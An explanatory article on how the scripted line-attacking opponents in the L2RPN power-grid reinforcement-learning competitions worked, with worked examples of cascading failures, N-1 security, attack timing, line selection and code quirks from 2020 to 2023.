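# Adversarial line-attack opponents in power grid control competitions

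## What happens when a power line is lost, and what was the agent asked to do?

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which computer programs operate a simulated high-voltage grid. RTE, the French transmission operator, started the series in 2019 to find out whether machine learning could help control rooms. Most of the leading entrants use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. In 2020, a program called the agent had to keep every consumer supplied while another program, the opponent, disconnected power lines at moments the agent could not foresee. Each forced disconnection, or attack, represents a lightning strike, an equipment fault or a cyber-attack. Whether an agent that survives these attacks would also cope with failures on a real grid depends a good deal on the physics of a lost line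 and the rules of the competition.

### From one lost line to a blackout

A transmission grid links power plants to towns and factories through substations, the nodes where lines meet. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) explains that power spreads over all the paths open to it, with more of it taking the paths with lower resistance, so nobody can choose the route it takes from a given plant to a given customer. Each line also has a thermal limit. Current heats the metal and makes it expand, so a line that carries too much sags until electricity can jump to the ground, which Kelly and colleagues give as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Protection equipment therefore disconnects an overloaded line (the line "trips"), and the power it carried moves to the remaining lines.

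Suppose a plant sends 300 megawatts (MW) to a town over three parallel lines, A, B and C, whose resistances are in the ratio 2:3:6. The flow on each line is inversely proportional to its resistance, so A carries 150 MW, B carries 100 MW and C carries 50 MW. A line's load factor, called rho in the competition software, is its flow divided by its limit. A line with a load factor above 1 is overloaded. The load factor is strictly a ratio of currents, but at a steady voltage, using power gives nearly the same result.

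| Line | Thermal limit | Flow with all lines in service | Flow after the loss of A | Flow after the loss of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 MW | 150 MW (load factor 0.75) | none | none |
| B | 160 MW | 100 MW (0.63) | 200 MW (1.25) | none |
| C | 120 MW | 50 MW (0.42) | 100 MW (0.83) | 300 MW (2.50) |

Nothing looks wrong until lightning takes out A and its 150 MW shift to the other two lines, leaving B 25% above its limit. The simulator runs in five-minute steps and tolerates an overload of this size for two or three of them. CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), the official competition page, gives two steps in its text and three in its list of settings. Above 200% of the limit, there is no grace period. Grid2Op's *Parameters*, part of the manual for the software on which the competitions ran, gives the example of a line with a limit of 150, which the simulator disconnects as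 soon as the flow reaches 300. So if nobody relieves B within ten or fifteen minutes, B trips, all 300 MW shift to C, C trips immediately, and the town loses power, even though only A had anything wrong with it. Engineers call this a cascading failure.

The competition's grid behaved the same way, with more lines involved. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' review of the 2020 event, describes a December scenario in which the opponent disconnected a very high-voltage line at six in the morning. The line had supplied much of the power used in one corner of the grid. Its flow moved to smaller lines nearby, overloading some and leaving others close to their limits, while consumption kept rising until ten.

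In the competition, a run ended as soon as any consumer lost supply, more than one power plant disconnected from the grid, or the grid split into separate islands. These conditions are far stricter than the EU's legal definition of a blackout. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which governs transmission grid operation, an operator's area is in the "blackout state" when it has lost more than half of its demand or has had no voltage at all for at least three minutes.

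### N-1 security

With all three lines in service, the example grid is within its limits, but only as long as nothing breaks. Operators aim for N-1 security, which means that the grid would stay within its limits after the loss of any single element, whether a line, a transformer or a power plant. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, call this property the root of the success of power systems. Operators rely on it mostly because they have little time to react. Lightning, wind and spontaneous equipment failure give little or no warning, and the next line may trip within minutes, so an operator who starts planning only after the first loss may already be too late. N-1 security is also easy to check in principle, by listing the possible losses and simulating each one. EU law requires operators to do this at least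 once every 15 minutes.

The operator could make the example grid secure by asking a plant close to the town to produce 75 MW more and the distant plant to produce 75 MW less. The three lines then carry a total of 225 MW, and if any one fails, the other two can take its share. The worst case is the loss of A, which brings B to a load factor of 0.94. If the operator makes this change before any line fails, it is a preventive action, and the operator pays for it every hour whether or not a line fails. If the operator makes it after A has failed but before B trips, it is a corrective action. A corrective action costs money only when a line is lost, but it has to take effect within ten or fifteen minutes, and the plant near the town may not be able to raise its output that fast.

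Real operators use both. The European Commission counts a grid as being in its "normal state" if the available remedies would keep it within limits after any loss on the operator's list, so a normal grid may still need a remedy after a loss. Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling* distinguishes the two standards more sharply. A grid is N-1 safe if no single loss on the list causes an overload. It is N-1 secure with corrective action if, for every loss on the list, some quick action would bring it back within limits. Every grid that meets the first standard also meets the second, but the reverse is not true. The example grid at 300 MW fails the first and meets the second only if the plants can change their output quickly enough.

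A lost line may also stay out for hours, while consumption and wind and solar output keep changing. Omnes and colleagues therefore pose what they call the continuous N-1 problem, in which the grid has to survive both the loss and the hours after it. Checking each moment separately can mislead. Grid2Op's example is a storage unit that can relieve the grid at any single step by discharging, but runs empty before the lost line comes back.

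Omnes and colleagues also argue that the rule is getting harder to satisfy. Ageing grids run closer to their limits, a changing climate may bring more extreme weather, and operators are moving from a time resolution of three hours to one of 15 minutes, which gives them more moments to examine than they have computing time for. Even on the competition's small grid, which has 59 lines, simulating the loss of every line at each of a week's 2,016 steps takes 118,944 simulations, not counting any to test remedies. A learned controller is attractive because it does most of its computing beforehand, in training. An opponent suits this approach because it tests a sample of the losses instead of all of them. It removes one line, and the simulation computes the consequences. An agent that survives has handled only the losses it met, which may be a small part of all the possible losses.

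### What the agent could see and do

At every step, the agent received the complete state of the grid: the flow on each line, production and consumption at each node, the substation configurations, and how long any disconnected line had been out. It could take two kinds of action in response.

A topology action switches a line in or out, or changes how equipment connects inside a substation. Operators can usually split a substation into two or more parts. While the parts are joined, all the lines entering the substation are connected to each other. After a split, power arriving at one part can no longer leave by the lines on another, so flows across the surrounding grid change. Switching costs almost nothing because the grid operator already owns the switches, and Kelly and colleagues think operators underuse this flexibility. Marot and colleagues put the number of possible topology actions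 at more than 70,000.

Redispatching raises the output of some power plants and lowers that of others by the same amount. It costs money because the operator has to pay both groups of producers. As a last resort, real operators can also cut off some customers to keep supplying the rest, but the 2020 agents could not. The simulator handled voltage and the overall balance of production and consumption, so the agent only had to manage the flow on the lines.

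At each step, the agent could change the status of one line and the configuration of one substation, and then had to leave that line or substation alone for three steps. A line that tripped through overload stayed out for at least 12 steps, or one hour. If the agent attempted something illegal, the simulator carried out no action. Redispatching had no waiting time, but plants can only ramp up or down so fast, and the agent could not redispatch wind or solar plants. Marot (2020), in *Learning to Run a Power Network in a sustainable world*, a presentation to prospective entrants, described these limits as a budget that agents should use carefully. Given these limits and the grace period, an agent that saw a moderate overload could reconfigure perhaps two or three substations before the line tripped, and it had to find the right ones among tens of thousands of possibilities.

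The agent could simulate an action before taking it, using either the current state of the grid or a forecast for the next step, five minutes ahead. This helped the agent check whether an action would clear a current overload, but the simulation did not predict which line the opponent would attack next or cover the period up to the evening peak.

Each trial simulation also took computing time, and an agent had 30 minutes for the entire test of 24 simulated weeks. An agent that survived every week would go through 48,384 steps, which leaves about 37 milliseconds for each. CodaLab reports that a desktop computer with the fast simulator written for the competition managed 618 steps a second on a grid of the same size, or about 1.6 milliseconds per step. If the agent's trial simulations ran at roughly that speed, it could run about twenty per step, too few for a full N-1 check at every step,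 which would take 59 simulations to test the loss of every line. But the agent could save time in quiet hours for difficult ones, and the opponent targeted only ten lines, so a narrower check was feasible.

### The 2020 robustness track

The opponent appeared in the robustness track of L2RPN at NeurIPS 2020, a large machine-learning conference. A parallel track without an opponent tested whether agents could adapt to a changing share of renewable energy. The organisers took the grid for the robustness track from part of the IEEE 118-bus system, a synthetic grid with 118 substations that has long been a common test case in power engineering. According to Grid2Op's *Available environments*, this part has 36 substations, 59 lines, 22 generators and 37 loads. Some of the loads represent connections to the rest of the original grid and become negative when power flows in.

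Entrants could train on up to 240 simulated years of production and consumption, and the organisers disclosed the opponent to them in advance. Entrants did not see the 24 test scenarios. Each scenario lasted a week, with two for every month of the year, and the organisers chose them to cover different kinds of difficulty, such as high winter demand or a surplus of renewable power. On each day of a scenario, the opponent could disconnect one line at a random time. During the main phase of the competition, entrants submitted agents and saw their scores on a validation set. In November, the organisers ran each team's last submission once on new scenarios to decide the ranking.

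Each scenario is scored on a scale with four reference points. An immediate blackout scores -100, doing nothing scores 0, completing the scenario scores 80, and completing it while cutting the cost of energy losses by 20% scores 100. The final score is the average over the 24 scenarios. An agent that exceeds the 30-minute limit receives -100.

A score of 0 means that an agent did only as well as one that never acts would have done in the same scenario, so it does not correspond to a fixed survival time. If the do-nothing agent could reach the end of the week, another agent that also reached the end scored 0 unless it reduced the losses. An average of 40 therefore does not mean that the agent completed half of the weeks.

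L2RPN WCCI 2020, named after the World Congress on Computational Intelligence, is a useful comparison because it had no opponent. It opened on 20 May 2020 and reached its test phase on 30 June, according to CodaLab's *L2RPN WCCI 2020 Competition* (2020). The robustness track opened eight days later. The WCCI grid was an earlier version of the same piece of the 118-bus system, with the same numbers of substations, lines, generators and loads as the robustness track's grid. Marot and colleagues treat the opponent as the only difference between the two competitions, while Omnes and colleagues call it the only major difference.

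Agents built for WCCI had handled lines lost to maintenance or overload, but never to an attack. Marot reported that the winning agent disconnected overloaded lines before the automatic protection could, which kept them available for reconnection. This tactic would have been less useful against an opponent, because an agent cannot reconnect an attacked line until the attack ends.

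## How did the scripted opponent of 2020 choose its attacks?

The opponent in the 2020 robustness track, which the organisers named WeightedRandomOpponent, was a short script that disconnected one of ten lines for four hours once a day. It chose the time and the line at random, with a mild preference for lines that were carrying more current than usual. The organisers used it in place of an opponent that always finds the attack that most harms the agent's performance, which is much harder to build.

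### A game with two players

Omnes and colleagues start from a game between two players with opposite goals. Each player has a policy, meaning a rule that gives its action in every state of the grid. Let π be the agent's policy, ψ the opponent's, and R_t the reward that the agent receives at step t. The best policies, π* and ψ*, have to satisfy two equations together:

π* = argmax over π of E[Σ R_t | π, ψ*]

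ψ* = argmin over ψ of E[Σ R_t | π*, ψ]

The sum runs over all the steps of a scenario, and E is the average over everything random in the game. π* achieves the highest possible average total against ψ*, and ψ* limits π* to the lowest possible average total, so neither player gains by changing its policy alone.

A small example illustrates such a pair. Suppose the agent can keep a grid in one of two configurations and has no time to switch after an attack. The first configuration survives the loss of line X but not of line Y, and the second survives the loss of Y but not of X. If the opponent always attacked X, the agent would settle on the first configuration, and the opponent would then do better to attack Y. Because each player can exploit a predictable choice by the other, the solution is for both to choose at random with equal odds, and the agent then survives half of the attacks. Even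 a perfect opponent may therefore have to choose its attacks at random.

An agent that does well against ψ*, the best opponent, may still do badly against another. Omnes and colleagues conclude that an agent robust to ψ* is robust to every other opponent. This is true of π*, in the sense that no opponent under the same limits can push its average reward lower, but it is not true of every agent that does well against ψ*. In the example, an agent that always uses the first configuration survives half of the attacks when the opponent chooses evenly, which is as well as any agent can do. But it would lose every time to an opponent that always attacks Y.

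The organisers also wanted the attacks to fall fairly evenly across the lines, partly for realism and partly so that entrants could not predict them. They added a penalty, μ × δ, to the total that the opponent tries to minimise, where δ is the number of attacks on the most attacked line minus the number on the least attacked line, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. In a week with seven attacks and ten attackable lines, δ is 7 if all the attacks hit the same line and 1 if they hit seven different lines. Attacking one line all week is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the agent's reward by at least 6μ more than spreading the attacks would. The goals of harming the agent and spreading the attacks conflict whenever the same line is the weak point every day.

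### Why the organisers wrote a rule instead

The organisers did not try to solve these equations, because ψ* depends on π*, the best possible agent, which entrants had yet to build. They needed an opponent that was ready before the competition and stayed the same for everyone. Omnes and colleagues list a trained opponent as an option but did not explore it, because training it would have required reliable and diverse agents to train against. They accepted that a fixed rule would probably differ from ψ*.

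The Grid2Op documentation describes another option, an "oracle opponent" that would simulate every possible attack on a given agent and then carry out the worst one. An agent that survived that attack would survive all the others. The developers considered such an opponent too hard to find in practice and used heuristics instead.

By a rough calculation, choosing a single attack by brute force would take 138,240 simulated steps (10 lines × 288 possible starting times a day × 48 steps per attack). The competition allowed an agent about 37 milliseconds per step, so the search would take almost an hour and a half. Repeating it for each of the 168 days in a 24-week test would take about ten days per submission, and Marot and colleagues counted more than 2,700 submissions in the main phase alone.

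Finding only the worst line to attack, at a moment already drawn at random, would have taken far less computing time, about 18 seconds per attack or 50 minutes per submission. This might have been feasible, but the opponent would have attacked the same weak line whenever losing it would do the most damage, and the penalty for uneven attacks was meant to discourage such repetition.

### The limits on an attack

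An opponent without limits can easily win. As Grid2Op's documentation points out, it can disconnect every line that supplies a consumer, and no agent can counter that. Omnes and colleagues therefore restricted the opponent to one line at a time, for four hours, once in each 24-hour period. They also gave it an attack budget and a fixed list of lines it could attack.

The list contained ten of the grid's 59 lines. The organisers chose lines that the scenarios already took out of service for maintenance, so that the competition would not be too difficult and the agents would already have dealt with the loss of each one. Even an agent trained without an opponent would have had some practice at running the grid without these lines. Unlike maintenance, the attacks came without warning and could come at a much worse hour. The opponent never attacked the other 49 lines, so it tested N-1 security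 for about a sixth of the lines.

### Drawing a time and a line

The source code of Grid2Op shows how the opponent works. The published code is newer than version 1.2.2, which the competition used, but its rule for choosing attacks matches the one that Omnes and colleagues give. It has four steps:

1. When an attack becomes possible, the opponent draws one of the next 288 steps, all equally likely, and waits for it.
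2. At that step, it sets aside any attackable line that is already out of service.
3. For each remaining line, it divides the present load factor by the line's usual value, which is the average load factor of that line over time.
4. It draws one line, with a probability proportional to this ratio, and disconnects it for 48 steps.

If every attackable line is already out at the chosen moment, the opponent tries again at the next step.

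Division by the usual value is called normalisation. Its effect is easiest to see with only three lines available:

| Line | Load factor now | Usual value | Ratio | Chance of attack | Chance without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 44% | 51% |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 33% | 17% |
| Third | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 22% | 31% |

The ratios add up to 4.5, so the first line's chance of being attacked is 2.0 / 4.5, or 44%. Without normalisation, the opponent would weigh the lines by their load factors alone, and the first line's chance would be 0.90 / 1.75, or 51%. Normalisation raises the second line's chance the most. That line carries less than a third of its capacity, but this is 1.5 times its usual load, so the opponent picks it more often than the third line, which is much more heavily loaded.

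The opponent chose which line to attack based on how loaded each line was compared with its own average. Marot and colleagues' summary, that it disconnects "one of the most loaded lines", is therefore a little misleading.

The organisers normalised the load factors to spread the attacks across the lines. In the settings that Grid2Op publishes for the robustness track, the ten lines' usual load factors range from 0.20 to 0.60 and add up to 4.2. When every line carries its usual load, each has a 10% chance of being the target. Without normalisation, the busiest line would have a 14% chance and the quietest 5%, so the busiest would be attacked three times as often.

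Even when each line is equally likely to be attacked, the attacks within a single week are usually uneven. Seven random draws from ten lines hit about five different lines on average, and they hit seven in only about 6% of weeks. The penalty in the equations counts attacks within one scenario, so the rule spreads attacks evenly only over many scenarios.

### How dangerous were the attacks?

The opponent was also meant to do damage, but its rule for choosing lines serves that goal only weakly. If one line is at 1.5 times its usual load factor while the other nine are at theirs, its chance of attack rises from 10% to only 14%. If all ten lines are at 1.5 times their usual load factors, as might happen on a cold winter evening, the increases cancel out and each line still has a 10% chance. The opponent also draws the time of an attack before it checks the state of the grid, so the timing doesn't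 favour difficult hours.

A high load factor is also an imperfect sign that losing the line would be dangerous. In the earlier example, a town receives 300 MW over lines A, B and C, which carry 150, 100 and 50 MW. If C had a limit of 60 MW instead of 120, it would have the highest load factor, at 0.83, against 0.75 for A and 0.63 for B. Losing C would still do no harm, because its 50 MW would move to A and B and raise their load factors only to 0.90 and 0.75. Losing A would overload both remaining lines, pushing B to 1.25 and C to 1.67. An opponent that weighted the lines by load factor alone would still attack C most often. To find which losses are dangerous, it would have to calculate where the power goes after each one, which WeightedRandomOpponent does not do.

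Suppose an agent handles every attack except the loss of one particular line during two hours of the evening peak, and the ten lines are equally likely targets. An attack lasts four hours, so it overlaps with those two hours if it starts within a six-hour window, which has a probability of 1/4. The chance that the opponent exposes the weakness is therefore 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5%, on a given day and about 16% over a week.

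The full test had 24 weeks, so if the weakness existed all year, the opponent would expose it about four times on average. But if it existed only from December to February, just six of those weeks could expose it, and there would be about a one in three chance that none did.

WeightedRandomOpponent's attacks resemble lightning strikes more than deliberate sabotage, but its rule does not closely match any one cause of failure. Lightning strikes lines regardless of their load, whereas the rule slightly favours lines carrying more than their usual load. A capable attacker would look for the line whose loss would do the most damage and wait for the worst hour to attack it.

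### Budget and cooldown

Two mechanisms limit how often the opponent can attack. One is the attack budget, and the other is the cooldown. The published settings for the robustness track are:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Initial budget | 144 |
| Increase in the budget per step | 0.16667 |
| Duration of an attack | 48 steps (4 hours) |
| Cooldown | 288 steps (24 hours) |

An attack seems to use 1 unit of the opponent's budget for each step it lasts. A comment in the settings calculates the opponent's gain per step, 0.16667, by dividing the duration of an attack by the cooldown, 48 / 288, which makes sense under this reading. Omnes and colleagues write only that every attack uses 1 unit. If that covered a whole attack, the budget would be pointless, because the opponent gains 0.16667 × 288 = 48 units a day, enough for 48 attacks.

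The source code confirms this second reading. Grid2Op calculates the cost of an attack as the number of lines and substations it affects, which is 1 for a single line. Before an attack starts, Grid2Op multiplies this cost by the attack's duration of 48 steps, and blocks the attack if the opponent has less than 48 units. It then deducts 1 unit at each step. The total cost is therefore 48, and the "cost of 1" in the paper is best understood as the cost per step.

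This is the current code, and the 2020 version could have differed. But a tutorial notebook from a version of Grid2Op close to the competition's suggests that it worked the same way. The notebook's opponent, on a small test grid, first attacks at step 96. Grid2Op's documentation gives example settings for a grid of that size, in which the budget starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per step. Under those settings, the budget reaches 48 units at exactly step 96. If the whole attack required only 1 unit, the opponent could have attacked at the second step.

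A cooldown counter limits the opponent to one attack in each 24-hour period, as Omnes and colleagues describe. The counter starts at 288, falls by one at each step, and rises by 288 with each attack. The opponent may attack whenever the counter is at 288 or below and no other attack is running. If the first attack comes at step 100, the counter jumps from 188 to 476, then falls back to 288 at step 288, when the second day begins. The next attack becomes possible at that same step whenever the first one occurs, as long as the first has finished by then.

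The code does not enforce a gap of at least 24 hours between attacks, although Grid2Op's documentation suggests one by calling the cooldown the minimum time between two attacks. An attack in the last four hours of one day can end just as the next day's attack begins. The second attack would hit a different line, because the first is still out when the opponent chooses, and the grid could be missing one line or the other for eight hours. Attacks can also be almost 48 hours apart, if one comes at the start of a day and the next at the end of the following day.

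If an attack is still running when a new day starts, the opponent waits for it to end before drawing the time of the next one, which can delay the schedule by up to four hours. Apart from these delays, a full week contains seven attacks.

An agent could learn the pattern in this schedule. Once the day's attack is over, no other can come until the next day, whereas lightning can strike again at any time. If no attack has come with 24 steps left in the day, the opponent will normally strike within those two hours. An agent could therefore take costly precautions late on a day without an attack and drop them as soon as the attack had ended.

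The budget never stops an attack that the cooldown would allow, so the organisers could have removed it without changing any attack. The opponent begins with 144 units, and each attack uses 48. By the earliest moment at which the cooldown permits a second attack, the opponent has gained 48 units and used 48, so it is back at 144. The same holds on every later day. Even just after an attack at the earliest permitted moment, the budget never falls below about 104.

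A budget would matter for an opponent with more freedom. If it could disconnect two lines at once, each attack would use 96 units, and after two such attacks it would have exhausted its reserve and could attack only every second day. The initial 144 units also matter, because without them the opponent would have needed all of the first day to save up for its first attack. According to a comment beside this setting, the opponent can attack from midday on the first day, but under the present code it has enough units to attack at the first step.

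### A simpler opponent

Grid2Op also contains RandomLineOpponent, which has neither the weighting nor the random timing. It gives every attackable line in service the same chance of attack, whatever its load, and attacks as soon as the budget and the cooldown allow. (The documentation describes the choice of line as "not uniformly" random, but the source code makes it uniform.)

With the example settings of zero initial budget and 0.5 units per step, the opponent first attacks at step 96. The cooldown delays the second attack until step 288, and later attacks follow every 288 steps. In a scenario that starts at midnight, the first attack comes at eight in the morning and every later one at midnight. This schedule would let an agent prepare at exactly the right time, and most of the attacks would end by four in the morning, before consumption rises.

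The random timing of WeightedRandomOpponent is therefore a much bigger improvement than its weighting. At an ordinary hour, when all ten lines are near their usual values, the two opponents choose lines in almost the same way.

### What each side could see

Omnes and colleagues gave the opponent the same view of the grid as the agent. Grid2Op's general design also lets an opponent use the agent's latest action, the opponent's remaining budget and information about the next step. WeightedRandomOpponent chooses a line using only the load factor of each of the ten attackable lines and whether it is in service. It does not record which attacks caused trouble earlier, so an agent with an obvious weak point runs no greater risk on the sixth day than on the first, whereas a learned opponent can exploit that weak point.

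Because the opponent's choice depends on the load factors, the agent has some influence over the attacks. If all ten lines are at their usual values and the agent halves the flow on one, that line's chance of attack drops from 10% to about 5%. If the agent switches the line out, the chance is zero while it stays out. An agent could prevent attacks altogether by switching out all ten lines, but the grid would then lose a sixth of its lines.

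The agent gets no warning of an attack, whereas planned maintenance appears in its observations beforehand, with a countdown and an expected duration. In the tutorial notebook, the observation just before the attack lists no maintenance for the line, and at the next step the line is disconnected. The agent can then see how many steps remain before it may reconnect the line, starting at 47. It can recognise an attack from this number, since a line that trips through overload has a much shorter wait and a line in maintenance would have been on the schedule.

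The countdown makes the agent's task easier because it shows from the first five minutes how long the line will be unavailable, so the agent can judge whether a temporary fix will last. When the countdown reaches zero, the agent has to reconnect the line itself. Otherwise, the line stays disconnected after the four-hour attack ends.

Entrants also knew which opponent they would face, because the competition page on CodaLab stated that the hidden test scenarios would use the opponent the organisers had disclosed. The starting kit of code and tutorials included a notebook on the robustness track and its opponent. Teams could train against the opponent for as long as they liked, and only the scenarios and the random draws were new in the test.

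Disclosure meant that every team prepared for the same task and no team lost because it had guessed wrongly about the rules. But it also let teams tailor their agents to this particular opponent. For example, an agent could use its limited computing time to simulate the loss of the ten attackable lines and ignore the other 49.

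## How was the opponent changed in later competitions?

The 2020 opponent attacked once a day for four hours, and an agent could learn that timetable. For the 2021 competition, the organisers kept the grid and the ten attackable lines but randomised the number and length of attacks. Two years later, they let the opponent attack three lines at once.

### Three principles that conflict

The 2021 competition took place at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning. Besides running the grid, agents now had to warn a human operator of blackouts they could not prevent. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) sets out three principles for the opponent. It should not be too aggressive, because the competition would then become a game far removed from real grid operation, and entrants might lose interest. It should be as unpredictable as possible, so that agents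 do not adapt to its attack patterns. It should also be equally aggressive towards every participant.

These principles are hard to satisfy together. The fairest opponent would attack the same lines at the same times for every agent, but anyone who discovered the schedule could prepare for it. If the opponent instead chose lines and times at random for each agent, nobody could prepare, but one agent might lose a major line at the evening peak while another lost a minor one at night. This luck matters because a blackout ends the scenario, so a single attack can decide one of the 24 week-long tests.

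Limiting the opponent's aggressiveness also makes its attacks much easier to predict than if it could attack any of the 59 lines, or several together. To avoid overly aggressive attacks, the organisers kept the opponent to one line at a time. They also reused the ten lines of 2020, so agents still knew which losses to prepare for. One of the example alarms that Marot and colleagues tried simulates the loss of each line on the list and warns the operator if the result looks bad.

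The alarms made unpredictable attacks more damaging for the agent. An alarm counted only if the agent sent it between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. If an attack brought the grid down within ten minutes, the agent could earn credit only if it had raised the alarm before the attack, when it had no way of knowing that one was coming.

### When does the next attack come?

The new opponent is called GeometricOpponent in Grid2Op, and its default settings fit the description of the 2021 competition. They put 24 hours, on average, between the start of one attack and the start of the next, with an average duration of four hours. That leaves an average wait of 20 hours, or 240 steps, after each attack ends. During this wait, every step has the same chance of starting an attack, known as the hazard rate:

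h = 1 / (12 × (24 − 4)) = 1/240, or about 0.4%

The 12 is the number of steps in an hour. A waiting time with a constant hazard rate follows a geometric distribution, which gives the opponent its name. The chance that n steps pass without an attack is (1 − h)ⁿ, which for a full day of 288 steps is (239/240)²⁸⁸, or about 30%. The 2020 opponent, by comparison, normally attacked every day.

The geometric distribution has no memory. However long the grid has been quiet, the chance of an attack in the next hour is the same. The 2020 rule was very different in this respect:

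| Situation | Chance of an attack in the next hour, 2020 | Chance with GeometricOpponent |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | 4% | 5% |
| 12 hours left, no attack yet today | 8% | 5% |
| 2 hours left, no attack yet today | 50% | 5% |
| 1 hour left, no attack yet today | 100% | 5% |
| Today's attack is over, at least an hour left | 0% | 5% |

Under the new rule, the hour does not help an agent predict when an attack will start. The agent also has to restore the grid quickly, because about one attack in twenty begins within an hour of the end of the previous one. It is safe from a new attack only while another is under way, because the opponent never runs two at once.

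Because the attacks are unpredictable, some weeks are much harder than others. A week under the default settings has seven attacks on average, as in 2020, but about one week in eight has four or fewer, and about the same share has ten or more. To keep this fair, the organisers used the same secret attack times and durations for every participant in the test scenarios. GeometricOpponent makes this easy because it draws the times and durations for the whole scenario before the first step, so the agent's actions cannot affect them.

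### How long does an attack last?

Each duration is a fixed two hours (24 steps) plus a random number of steps. In Grid2Op, the fixed part represents the time for safety procedures, and the random part represents investigation and repair. The random part again follows a geometric distribution, with a 1/24 chance of ending at each step, so it also averages two hours.

Most attacks are therefore shorter than the average. About 64% last four hours or less, and about 13% last more than six. Marot and colleagues give an upper limit of eight hours, but GeometricOpponent itself has no limit, so about 5% of attacks would last longer than that. The competition may have applied the limit through a separate setting, since a comment in the code mentions a "longest allowed time" for attacks.

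A long attack is more likely to overlap with a peak in consumption, and in 2020 the agent never had to wait more than four hours to reconnect the line. But the random duration probably created less uncertainty than it seems to. GeometricOpponent passes the duration to the simulator when the attack starts, and in 2020 the simulator showed the agent a countdown based on it. If it did the same in 2021, the agent could tell within one step whether the attack would last two hours or seven.

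### Which line does the opponent choose?

The 2020 opponent compared each line's load factor with that line's own average. GeometricOpponent drops this comparison and ranks the available lines by their present load factors, from 0 for the least loaded to n − 1 for the most loaded of n lines. The probability of attacking the line with rank k is proportional to

4^(k / (n − 1))

so the most loaded line is always four times as likely a target as the least loaded. With ten lines, each step up the ranking raises the probability by about 17%, from 4.5% at the bottom to 18% at the top.

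Take the three lines used earlier to illustrate the 2020 rule:

| Line | Load factor now | Usual value | Chance under the 2020 rule | Chance with GeometricOpponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.45 | 44% | 57% |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.20 | 33% | 14% |
| Third | 0.55 | 0.55 | 22% | 29% |

The second line is the least loaded of the three, so it falls from second place to last. Marot and colleagues justify the change by saying that heavily loaded lines are generally the most prone to failure. The organisers thus accepted a less even spread of attacks than they had wanted in 2020. Of the roughly 168 attacks in a full test, a line that was always the most loaded would receive about 31, and one that was always the least loaded about eight.

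Using ranks also discards information. A line at 0.95 and a line at 0.40 may be neighbours in the ranking, and their chances of being attacked then differ by only 17%. The rule also doesn't make attacks more likely when the whole grid is under strain, because the hazard rate is the same at every hour. The new opponent is harder to predict than the old one, but it is no better at finding the line whose loss would do the most damage.

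The organisers also accepted some unfairness in how the opponent chooses lines. It ranks them at the moment of the attack, after the agent's earlier actions have changed the flows, so two agents can lose different lines at the same minute of the same scenario. This difference is partly deserved, since an agent that keeps an important line lightly loaded makes an attack on it less likely. But a difference in score between two agents can also come partly from the lines they happened to lose, even though the attack schedule was identical. Grid2Op has since gained a class, FromEpisodeDataOpponent, that takes its attacks from the record of an earlier run. It could give every agent identical attacks, but they would then no longer depend on the load.

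### An apparent mistake in the code

In Grid2Op, GeometricOpponent cancels an attack if any attackable line is already out of service, although according to a comment in the code, it does so if all of them are out. The opponent also removes the attack from its list before checking the lines, then tries the next one a step later. If the line is still out, that attack is lost too. At this rate, seven attacks would be lost in 35 minutes.

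Maintenance on one of the ten lines could therefore end the attacks for the rest of the week. An agent could also end them by switching out one of these lines at the right moment, or by failing to reconnect a line after an attack. Under the 2020 rule, it would have had to switch out all ten. Agents would also no longer all face the same attack schedule, because the schedule would depend on which lines each agent kept in service. Marot and colleagues do not mention either effect, and the version that ran in 2021 may have been different. Anyone who uses the published class for training or testing should still count the attacks that actually take place.

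### 2022: a larger grid

The 2022 competition moved to the whole 118-substation grid. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with 186 lines and 62 generators, with less than 3% of its electricity from fossil fuels. Agents could also use seven batteries and curtail generator output, which gave them more ways to respond to a lost line.

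Grid2Op lists the 2022 grid as having an opponent but does not give the opponent's class, attackable lines or attack rate. It describes the 2023 opponent as the first that could attack more than one line at a time, so the 2022 opponent must have attacked only one at a time. The 2022 opponent was most likely GeometricOpponent, which was available by then.

*L2RPN Delft 2023*, another competition on a similar theme, was named after TU Delft, a Dutch university. Its main phase ran from July to September 2023, according to CodaLab. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers it under the same heading as the 2022 competition, which suggests that the Delft competition reused the 2022 grid. If so, it probably used the same opponent.

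### 2023: three areas, three opponents

The other 2023 competition, which RTE organised with the Paris region, changed the opponent much more. The organisers divided the 118-substation grid into three areas, and the opponent could attack one line in each at the same time. In exchange, the agent could change one line and one substation per area at each step, three times as many as before. It could also simulate up to an hour ahead, while earlier agents had only a five-minute forecast.

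This description matches GeometricOpponentMultiArea, a class that runs a separate GeometricOpponent in each area, each with its own list of lines, random numbers and timer. The class merges all active attacks into one. According to Grid2Op's documentation, simultaneous attacks all last as long as the shortest of them, but in the code each attack runs for its own duration.

What this does to the grid depends on the attack rate, which the documentation does not give for 2023. With the default settings in every area, there would be 21 attacks in an average week, three times as many as in 2021. Each area would have a line under attack for a sixth of the time. If the three opponents act independently, the grid as a whole would then spend:

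- 42% of the time with at least one line under attack, compared with 17% for a single opponent
- 7% of the time, or about 12 hours a week, with two or three lines under attack
- 0.5% of the time, or about three quarters of an hour a week, with all three

Two attacks would begin in the same five-minute step only about once in 14 weeks, but about 31% of attacks would hit one area while another was still missing a line. The agent would have had time to adjust to the first loss, but it might have used up the grid's spare capacity doing so. The organisers could also have lowered the rate in each area to keep the total near one attack a day, and overlaps would then have been much rarer.

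N-1 security covers the loss of a single element, so an agent in this competition sometimes faced more than the standard requires. The division into areas limited this, because two neighbouring lines in the same area could not be under attack together, even though one might take over most of the other's flow. In earlier competitions, an attack could coincide with maintenance or an overload trip elsewhere, so agents had already faced grids with two lines missing before 2023.

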